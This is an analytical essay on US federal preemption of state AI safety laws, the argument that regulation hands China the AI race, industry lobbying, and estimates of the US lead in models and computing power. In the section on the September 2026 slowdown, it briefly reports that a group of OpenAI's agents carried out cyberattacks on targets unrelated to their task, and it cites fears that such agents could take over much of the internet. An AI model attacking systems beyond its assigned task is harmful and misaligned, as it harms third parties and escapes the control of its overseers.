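The moratorium could be defended as a temporary measure that would have given Congress, which is slow, time to write a national law before state rules became too entrenched to replace. This is a reasonable argument for a short pause, but much less so for a ten-year one in a field where models are outdated within months. A pause would also have reduced the pressure on Congress to act, because companies free of state rules would have had little reason to ask for federal ones. Consistent with this, Bullock recounts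 that after the moratorium failed, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported it, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a preemption bill and found one only after agreeing to substantial federal rules.

The patchwork argument also depends on how much the laws differ. California, New York and Illinois have comprehensive frontier safety laws, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, and the most urgent ones within 24, meets all three states' deadlines. It could write one safety framework for all three states and commission one audit for Illinois. The remaining differences, such as the ownership filings, are inconvenient but unlikely to delay a model.

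The argument is stronger outside frontier safety, where state laws on chatbots, hiring, watermarks and training data vary more. For instance, the sponsors of the federal bill discussed below object to California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to publish a summary of their training data. A start-up with ten employees may struggle to comply with several such laws. State laws on frontier safety could also diverge more in future, and Congress can set a common standard more easily before that happens.

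### Preemption in exchange for federal rules

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (December 2026) counted three serious frontier AI bills in Congress and reported that none of them preempts stronger state laws. They called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". The main bipartisan proposals earlier in the year, including the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July, would all have displaced state laws.

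| Proposal | State laws displaced | Duration | Federal rules offered in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the House budget bill, May 2025 | Most laws restricting AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | 10 years | None |
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models | 3 years | Transparency, incident reports, audits |
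| FRONTIER Act as introduced (H.R. 9925), July 2026 | New duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to suspend a model |
| Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, September 2026 | State AI laws; no text published | Not published | Duty of care and a power to block unsafe models |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI Act and MONITOR Act, late 2026 | None that are stronger than the federal rules, according to Hashim and colleagues | Not applicable | Evaluations and a power to block dangerous models |

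Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Trahan wrote that the capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it. Her office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, turning their main requirements into national ones that state attorneys general could help enforce. The draft would preempt other laws without replacing them, including California's training-data law and part of the state's watermarking law. It would not preempt state rules on how people use AI systems after release, or general laws on matters such as civil rights and product liability.

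The sponsors also cited foreign competition, warning in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that other nations were shaping AI standards around their own interests and that the United States "shouldn't cede that ground". On this argument, the rivalry is a reason to have federal rules, because without its own standards the United States has little to offer allies who are choosing between American and foreign ones.

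Much of the dispute over the draft concerned the words "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Some commentators thought this phrase covered only the three frontier safety laws and future ones like them. Bullock considers this unlikely, because courts usually look at what a state law does rather than how it is labeled. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, the Supreme Court held that a federal law on slaughterhouses preempted the ban, because the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses. Similarly, a state law about chatbots might be preempted if a company could comply only by changing how it trained its model.

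On this reading, the draft would also have displaced Colorado's SB 189 and a Texas law that prohibits developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced some states' child safety rules for chatbots. Bullock was even more worried about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029, as AI becomes more dangerous. He thought the draft's federal rules were the best proposed so far and better than the state laws they would replace, but concluded that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its preemption. He thought trading only the three frontier laws for the federal rules would have been "a very reasonable compromise".

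Others objected to the timing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that Congress can displace state laws at once, whereas the federal system would need evaluation methods and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. For some time, developers might therefore face neither state rules nor working federal ones. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, warned in *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards* that a weak federal standard can act as a moratorium by stopping states from passing stronger ones. Under either objection, a bill could satisfy the patchwork argument and still leave developers lightly regulated.

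Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). The article still described it as the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, kept the frontier safety provisions and narrowed the preemption. Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reporting (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). States could still pass laws to protect minors, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, and set rules for their own purchases. California's training-data law would probably survive, since it isn't about catastrophic risk, and so would state protections for whistleblowers.

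Neither the bill's definitions nor section 9 explains what makes an obligation "new". SB 53 could remain in force if the word means adopted after the federal law, but much of it would be preempted if the word means going beyond the federal duties. The summary from Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at statutes like SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which suggests that the sponsors intended the second meaning. The passage on incident reporting is also broader than the summary implies. It covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones, so it might block a state from requiring reports of a medical chatbot giving dangerous advice.

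Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* raised a similar concern about laws that protect patients and consumers. The group, which campaigns for AI safeguards, also noted that the July bill had dropped the three-year limit on preemption. Preemption would begin immediately and never expire, while the market for outside assessors would take years to develop. In that respect, the July bill was harsher on the states than the June draft, although it displaced fewer of their laws.

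The six representatives who introduced the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, used the campaign against state laws' language about a patchwork and American leadership to support binding federal rules. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that innovation and guardrails were both necessary to stay ahead of America's adversaries.

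By September, Cruz was helping to write binding federal rules. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that Cruz was working with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Cruz had earlier sought preemption with no federal rules, but was now considering it alongside a power that could delay a model far longer than SB 53 would. Anyone who thinks that every month counts should therefore find this bill more alarming than the state laws it would replace.

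The House bill, H.R. 9925, was still in committee in September. On November 19, Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow. Hashim and colleagues include this updated version among their three proposals, so their statement about preemption does not apply to H.R. 9925 as introduced. Another of the three is the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two House Democrats and a Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah, which would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The third, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. If none of the three preempts stronger state laws, states could add to the federal requirements, which the July bill would have prevented in the areas it covered.

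Trahan may have lost her main Republican partner by dropping preemption. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking, and preemption could well return in exchange for his support. Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when its term ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them and settle the question of state laws in the next Congress.

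## Who makes the argument, and what do they gain from it?

The companies that would have to obey frontier AI rules were warning about Chinese competition before anyone proposed those rules. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in April 2018, a press photographer captured his notes, which included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies" as a reply to calls to break up Facebook. The next year Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, said that China's technology companies were "not going to be broken up". The AI Now Institute included both examples in a history of the argument, along with the 2021 trade association paper against the House antitrust bills. After that paper, former defense officials made much the same case in a letter. Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organizations funded by or linked to large technology companies.

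Sandberg's point soon looked weaker, because Beijing began enforcing its own antitrust rules more strictly against Alibaba and Tencent. President Biden also rejected the reasoning in a July 2021 order that called for more competition at home as the answer to foreign monopolies. But in 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce used the argument in another dispute, citing the AI race with China to oppose a federal privacy bill.

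The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, gave official recognition to the AI rivalry between the US and China. It warned of an "AI-accelerated competition", and its recommendations included government funding for a national AI research infrastructure. After the commission closed in October 2021, Schmidt and its other leaders continued the work at the privately funded Special Competitive Studies Project. This version of the argument supports public spending on AI, so companies can gain from it even if the government doesn't relax any rules.

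### What senators heard in 2023 and 2024

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of recorded testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented and grouped short passages from the hearings by theme. Industry witnesses often expressed the beliefs that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American AI companies are doing necessary work that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". Senators took up all three.

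AI nationalism is broader than the race argument. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia came closest to making the race argument when he told senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, but he doesn't object to regulation in the passage Leach quotes. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, warned against adopting rules that China already had, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that China leaves its developers alone.

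Leach also sees a contradiction in industry witnesses' claims that AI is unstoppable and yet so fragile that regulation could stifle it. People who make the race argument can reply that AI will certainly be developed somewhere and that regulation affects where.

The study is better evidence of what people said than of how much influence their claims had. Leach gives representative quotations but doesn't count how often each theme appeared. The witness totals are also inconsistent, since the results section says ten of sixteen witnesses came from industry but the methods section gives a total of 21. Hearing these claims didn't necessarily turn senators against regulation. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee and whom Leach quotes on the benefits and inevitability of AI, later co-sponsored the bill that would require federal approval for advanced models.

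Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, moved the other way. At the first of these hearings, in May 2023, he proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the license of a company that broke safety standards. In May 2025 he was one of the four witnesses who agreed with Senator Cruz that a heavy-handed European approach would be disastrous. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, because Altman had wanted to spare smaller developers and Cruz's question was vague, but licensing is about the heaviest rule anyone has proposed for AI.

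Altman may have changed his mind because China was catching up. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed about as well as several American models. But OpenAI had opposed California's SB 1047 five months earlier, so DeepSeek cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI's commercial position had also changed. In 2023 it was well ahead, and licensing would have been a greater obstacle to the companies trying to catch up than to OpenAI.

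### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Companies had until March 15, 2025, to tell the White House what they wanted in the AI Action Plan. Their requests differed, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, and they used China to support quite different ones.

OpenAI relied on the argument most heavily when it asked for relief from state laws. In the company's submission, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), counted 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. He proposed that companies that voluntarily cooperate with the federal government get protection from state rules on frontier model security in return. He argued that China would benefit from "regulatory arbitrage" because states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. This claim is more precise than most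 versions of the race argument, and it is plausible for a Chinese model that anyone can download free. But it mainly concerns competition for American customers, and it does not include an estimate of how long a state law would delay the next American model.

Google also wanted Congress to override state rules on frontier AI, but its own summary justified this by citing the "chaotic patchwork" those rules would create. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, likewise wanted the federal government rather than the states to govern how companies develop models. It asked for laws against harmful uses of AI instead of rules on development, and argued mainly on behalf of start-ups.

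OpenAI wanted the government to confirm that developers could train models on copyrighted works without permission. If Chinese developers had unlimited data and American ones did not, the company wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Meta also asked for this right, and opposed export controls on open-weight models, arguing that they would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that both companies had lobbied for these policies before anyone had heard of DeepSeek, and called OpenAI's prediction about copyright absurd. (Its author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.) A company with billions of dollars could pay to license data without losing much time. Meta's argument is weaker because Chinese developers can download its models too, and researchers had already used one to build applications for the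 Chinese military.

Anthropic cited the same rival in asking for more government involvement. It reported that R1 had answered most of its questions about biological weapons, even plainly malicious ones, and concluded that the government needed to be able to test foreign and domestic models quickly. It also asked for tighter limits on chip exports. In a later paper on American leadership in AI, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of exploiting gaps in those limits and of "distillation attacks", in which they collect the outputs of American models to imitate them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, because the measures would hold back its competitors.

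By Platformer's count, the word "safety" appeared once in each of the OpenAI and Google submissions and never in Meta's. Google asked that developers not be held responsible when customers misuse their models. Any company would like less liability, whether or not it faced competition from China.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Meta reported spending about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and $26 million in 2025. Over the same period, OpenAI's spending rose from $1.8 million to about $3 million, and Anthropic's from $0.7 million to a little over $3 million. These totals cover every subject the companies raised with the government, so they do not measure how much anyone spent promoting the race argument. Anthropic's lobbyists often asked for rules that others opposed.

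The campaign money is larger and easier to connect to regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums), started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It raised $125 million that year. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. The group's leaders said that state laws like his would slow American progress and give China a chance to win. But its advertisements against him attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that supplies software to the immigration authorities. The strategists presumably thought this would matter more to Democratic voters in New York than the AI race. Even without mentioning China, such advertisements could discourage legislators elsewhere from sponsoring AI bills.

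Leading the Future's nonprofit arm also announced a $10 million campaign for a single national AI law. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards.

### The charge of self-interest

The AI Now Institute argues that the largest technology companies promote the race cynically, because it protects them from antitrust and privacy law and attracts public money. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence, and that Americans who stood to gain from the idea had done much to spread it.

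Having a motive to make a claim does not make the claim false. OpenAI would benefit if Congress believed that state laws helped China, but that belief could still be true. However, companies have used the argument against whatever rule they faced, including rules that had nothing to do with frontier AI. That record is a reason to ask for evidence each time, though it does not settle whether the argument is right in a particular case.

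The motives of those making the argument matter more for some premises than others. Outsiders can test American and Chinese models and estimate the gap between them, so it makes little difference who first claimed that China was close. But developers know far better than anyone else how long an audit or a government test would delay a model, and they have reason to exaggerate. Lawmakers should therefore be most skeptical of companies' testimony about delay. By the same reasoning, they should take more notice when a company asks for rules that would cost it money.

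### The call for a slowdown in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for AI companies to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three of his main competitors publicly agreed within nine hours: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Google DeepMind chair Demis Hassabis, and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

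In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for the change. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and a group of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks on targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like that of employees. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
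2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law made such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, including China.

During a trip to Ireland the next day, President Trump answered a question about whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. He said that America was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He accepted that there could be some guardrails but named none. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson also wanted "some guardrails" but said that losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

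Trump went further on September 14 and called the warnings a "hoax" in a phone call with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks suspected "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that would shut out newer rivals. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports both responses. They are hard to reconcile, because regulation that ruined Anthropic and OpenAI would not protect their position.

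Sacks's suspicion is reasonable in itself. Karpf, a critic of the industry who wants more regulation, also noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares. A company in front has less to fear from a general slowdown than one trying to catch up, though Musk endorsed the essay too, and his company was not in front. Sacks added that developers faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. The same companies have now been accused of self-interest both for opposing regulation and for requesting it, so the accusation cannot show which policy is right.

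Sacks also told the companies that they were free to slow down voluntarily and that he would support them if they thought their models were dangerous enough. This fits badly with his claim that every month counts, because a voluntary delay loses as much time as a compulsory one. He was addressing both OpenAI and Anthropic, which weakens the possible reply that other developers would keep the American lead while one paused. He seems to object at least partly to government control itself.

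### Why officials kept the argument

Trump repeated the race argument within a day of frontier developers changing their minds. This counts against the simplest lobbying account, in which officials made the argument only because those developers wanted them to. But the White House took only two weeks to settle on a response, and views that companies had encouraged for years would not disappear so quickly.

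Other businesses still opposed a slowdown. Huang dismissed the risks as overblown, and Nvidia would probably sell fewer chips if its customers trained models more slowly. Trump had his own reasons. He regards AI as a great help to the economy, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, writes that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. Some supporters had no obvious business interest, such as Leavy (2026), who defended Trump's instinct as correct in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Many officials probably make the argument because they believe it, whatever part companies played in persuading them.

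White House officials have not applied the argument consistently. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a couple of weeks, because it feared that users could get around the models' cybersecurity protections. Officials were evidently willing to delay a leading American model when they judged the danger themselves.

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It called for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means it is not legally binding. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for legislation that would require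 audits and embedded evaluators and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

Amodei still holds the race argument's view of China. In his November essay, he insisted that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he reconciled this with caution by saying that if the United States was two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that lead on making its systems safe. Export controls would help by lengthening the lead. In his September essay, he likewise warned that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them.

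Amodei and Trump therefore disagree mainly about whether the US should use its lead or preserve it. Amodei's plan depends heavily on the size of the lead, because he hoped that slowing down would gain an extra year or two for safety research. By Sacks's estimate, even one year would use up the whole lead, unless China also slowed down or export controls held its developers back.

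## How large is the US lead, and would a short delay lose it?

On December 3, 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) performed about as well as an American model released 93 days earlier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated this gap from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The Chinese model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the American one was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to match its score.

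The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had offered the model through its own servers since October 23, and the lag on that date was 52 days. Earlier Chinese models trailed by more at release, Kimi K3 by 95 days and DeepSeek's R1 by 130.

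Other tests show a larger gap. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *Open-weight models* that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model on its cyber index was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested two slightly older Chinese models and put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Cybersecurity matters more to the race argument than most subjects do because the argument's proponents are worried about military power.

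On its general index, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* pooled about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on public questions but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so public tests may understate the lag. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the analyst Dan Wang put the American lead at six to nine months, the same range David Sacks gave in June.

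Most of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are nearly the same now, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American. But these studies would miss a Chinese company that kept its best model closed.

Public benchmark scores leave out models that companies have not released. Parrack (2026) recounts in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns, so it had built at least one model that outsiders could not score. Raschka also warns that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models. The true American lead is therefore probably longer than the public one, but nobody has a good estimate of the difference, and Chinese developers may have better unreleased models too.

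On these figures, the first premise is true of models. If a rule delayed every American developer by three months and China lost no time, the general lead that Raschka measured would disappear and the cybersecurity lead would shrink by about half.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in computing power, often called compute, is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the data center's capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center,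 SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. They expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028. Two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

National comparisons give a similar picture. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI computing at about nine to one, and Wang at about seven to one. The advantage could well grow. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) expects Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is less powerful. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), the best American chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027.

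A country can be this far behind in chips but close behind in models because training a leading model takes only a fraction of the country's computing power. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* compares a country with limited compute to a manufacturer with few production lines, which can still build one flagship product but cannot make many or try out many designs. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) also concludes that China can train competitive models but has less capacity to deploy them widely, experiment and serve customers abroad.

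Returns to computing power also diminish. Arbel and Tokson note that they are log-linear, meaning each tenfold increase in resources yields roughly the same improvement. By that reasoning, a country with a ninth of the computing power is behind by only about one such improvement.

Training a single model depends on how many chips one developer can bring together. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argued that China had enough chips to match training runs that used about 100,000, but that a single frontier model might need millions by 2030 if the trend continued. Colossus 2 already has the capacity of about 1.1 million H100s. Chinese models may therefore not stay as close to American ones as they are now, even if American developers follow stricter rules.

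Chinese developers also have more computing power than Huawei's output suggests, because they use American chips. Blablová and Rahman, two Epoch AI researchers, found that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still relied mainly on Nvidia chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. An export lawyer told the outlet that this training may have happened in data centers outside China.

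The United States also has an advantage in funding. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to Brookings. Wang adds that American companies attract many of China's researchers with higher salaries and better access to chips. China's main advantage is electricity, and Yew and Wen think the power infrastructure it is building could help narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026). So far, though, access to chips has limited China more than access to power.

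Requiring developers to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor has little effect on any of this. It doesn't reduce the number of chips Nvidia makes or the number of engineers who want to work in California. Severe rules could deter investors, which would eventually shrink the US lead in computing, but that is a different claim from saying that a delay of a few months would lose it.

### How methods spread

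Chinese developers also stay close because they can learn from American ones, in several ways that Arbel and Tokson describe. In 2017, Google published the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about how it built the model, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own version, R1, four months later.

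Developers can also catch up through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Companies also hire one another's researchers, and a government could steal technology that its companies cannot copy. Parrack warns that American developers are not on track to protect themselves against a foreign state.

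People disagree about how much China depends on distillation. American companies strengthened their defenses against it in the late summer of 2026, and Chinese developers then released no major models for about two months, which some people took as proof that they had relied on copying. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the Chinese site iFeng, She Zongming (2026) presents Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, because Moonshot improved its model despite the stronger defenses. Moonshot attributes the improvement to its own changes to the model's architecture. This is some evidence against the copying explanation, but two months is a short test, and Moonshot could have been using answers it had collected from American models earlier.

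The dependence matters because a US delay would also slow Chinese developers. Suppose they lose half a month for every month that the American frontier stands still. A three-month delay would then shorten the lead by only a month and a half. In the formula L − d + c, d would be three months and c would be a month and a half, without any decision by Beijing. The effect would take time to appear, since Chinese developers could still learn from existing American models, and it would disappear if they could advance just as fast alone. No one has measured how much they would slow down, but anyone who says that China keeps up only by copying should expect the slowdown to be large.

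### Does the race have an end?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI competition has no finish line, partly because in past arms races superpowers gained only temporary advantages from new weapons before their rivals built the same ones. The only lasting way to win, they argue, would be to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission, and hardly anyone in Washington openly proposes that. They also doubt that the leader would keep its customers, who can switch models easily and care about price and speed as well as intelligence.

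They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and skills that are hard to write down. This suggests that the American lead in chips is more durable than its lead in models.

However, a temporary lead can be valuable. A country that stays six months ahead in cyberattack and defense keeps an advantage, even though its rival eventually learns each technique. The argument about the finish line refutes the claim that the United States could win once and then relax. It is a weaker reply to Prasad and Welch, who worry about what China might do during a brief period of parity.

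In the autumn of 2026, the best public Chinese and US models were nearly level on benchmarks. When the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, and ahead of other leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. By early December, Anthropic had a clearer lead with Fable 5.2. These few weeks are little evidence of what a Chinese government would do with a real military advantage, but they show that the gap can narrow and widen again within two months.

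OpenAI's troubles that year are also a partial test of what a delay does. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release delayed the company by weeks to months. The United States kept its lead because Anthropic and other American developers kept going. A federal rule would slow all of them at once, so OpenAI's experience is only mildly reassuring.

### If AI speeds up AI research

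A lead of a few months could be worth far more if AI systems start doing most of the work of building better ones. The developer with the best model would then have the most capable system for AI research, and could use it to build the next model sooner. Many people call the resulting acceleration an intelligence explosion.

If AI progress became ten times as fast, a country three months ahead would be ahead by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. A three-month delay just before the acceleration could set a country back by the same amount, unless it made up the time. A tenfold speedup is not far-fetched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half of whom thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five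 years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Arbel and Tokson reply that such a lead would last only if growth were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns because chips, factories and electricity would limit how fast even a brilliant AI could improve itself. They think China would catch up once its own systems began improving themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that skeptics expect new ideas to be held up in procurement and production, and that espionage might make any advantage short-lived.

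These replies don't fully answer the argument. A rival three months behind reaches the same stage three months later, but the leader may be able to do a great deal in the meantime, such as finding weaknesses in the rival's computer networks. If growth were fast enough, a three-month lead might be decisive even if it were temporary. People who take this possibility seriously have the best reason to care about short delays, but also the most reason to worry about losing control of the AI.

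They should also care most about chips. With more chips, a developer can run more experiments and more AI researchers at the same time. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, and that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that rate, the American developer could regain three lost months in a little over three months. The number is speculative, and the regained lead would still be open to theft. But the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts that China's chipmakers will still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, which it expects to be the crucial period.

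Rendall and colleagues point out that coding agents now play a crucial role in AI engineering, which they think is arguably an early stage of the process. Dario Amodei cited the same trend as a reason to slow down. But an agent that writes code for a human researcher does not yet complete the whole cycle, in which AI would choose the questions, run the experiments and build its successor.

If the cycle were already favoring the United States, the gap between public models should be widening. Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when Moonshot published its weights. These figures come from different indexes, so small changes mean little, but they show no clear sign that the US lead is compounding. But the effect could be appearing first in unreleased models. Chinese developers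 also use coding agents.

### Selling advanced chips to China

If every month of the lead counts, the government should be at least as careful about selling China advanced chips as about regulating American developers. The United States began restricting these sales in 2022 and later tightened the limits. In 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy Nvidia's H200 chip. In January 2026, his administration began reviewing export applications case by case instead of presuming they would be denied. It also imposed a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

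According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, Nvidia's H200 chip exceeds the performance limit in the export rules almost tenfold, even though it is not the company's best. Trump refused to allow sales of the stronger B30A, which IFP estimated would have let Chinese developers build supercomputers as powerful as American ones for about 20% more.

By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the transfer of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The buyers included Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, all of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military. In *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, Stanciuc (2026) cites reporting by The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official,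 pushed staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over other agencies' objections.

An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so these approvals covered the equivalent of nearly 880,000 H100s, about eleven times the capacity of Horinger. By comparison, Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei's total sales of its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, were equivalent to about 690,000 H100s by the end of March. If Chinese companies had received every chip approved, the sales would probably have helped them far more than a reporting duty in California would.

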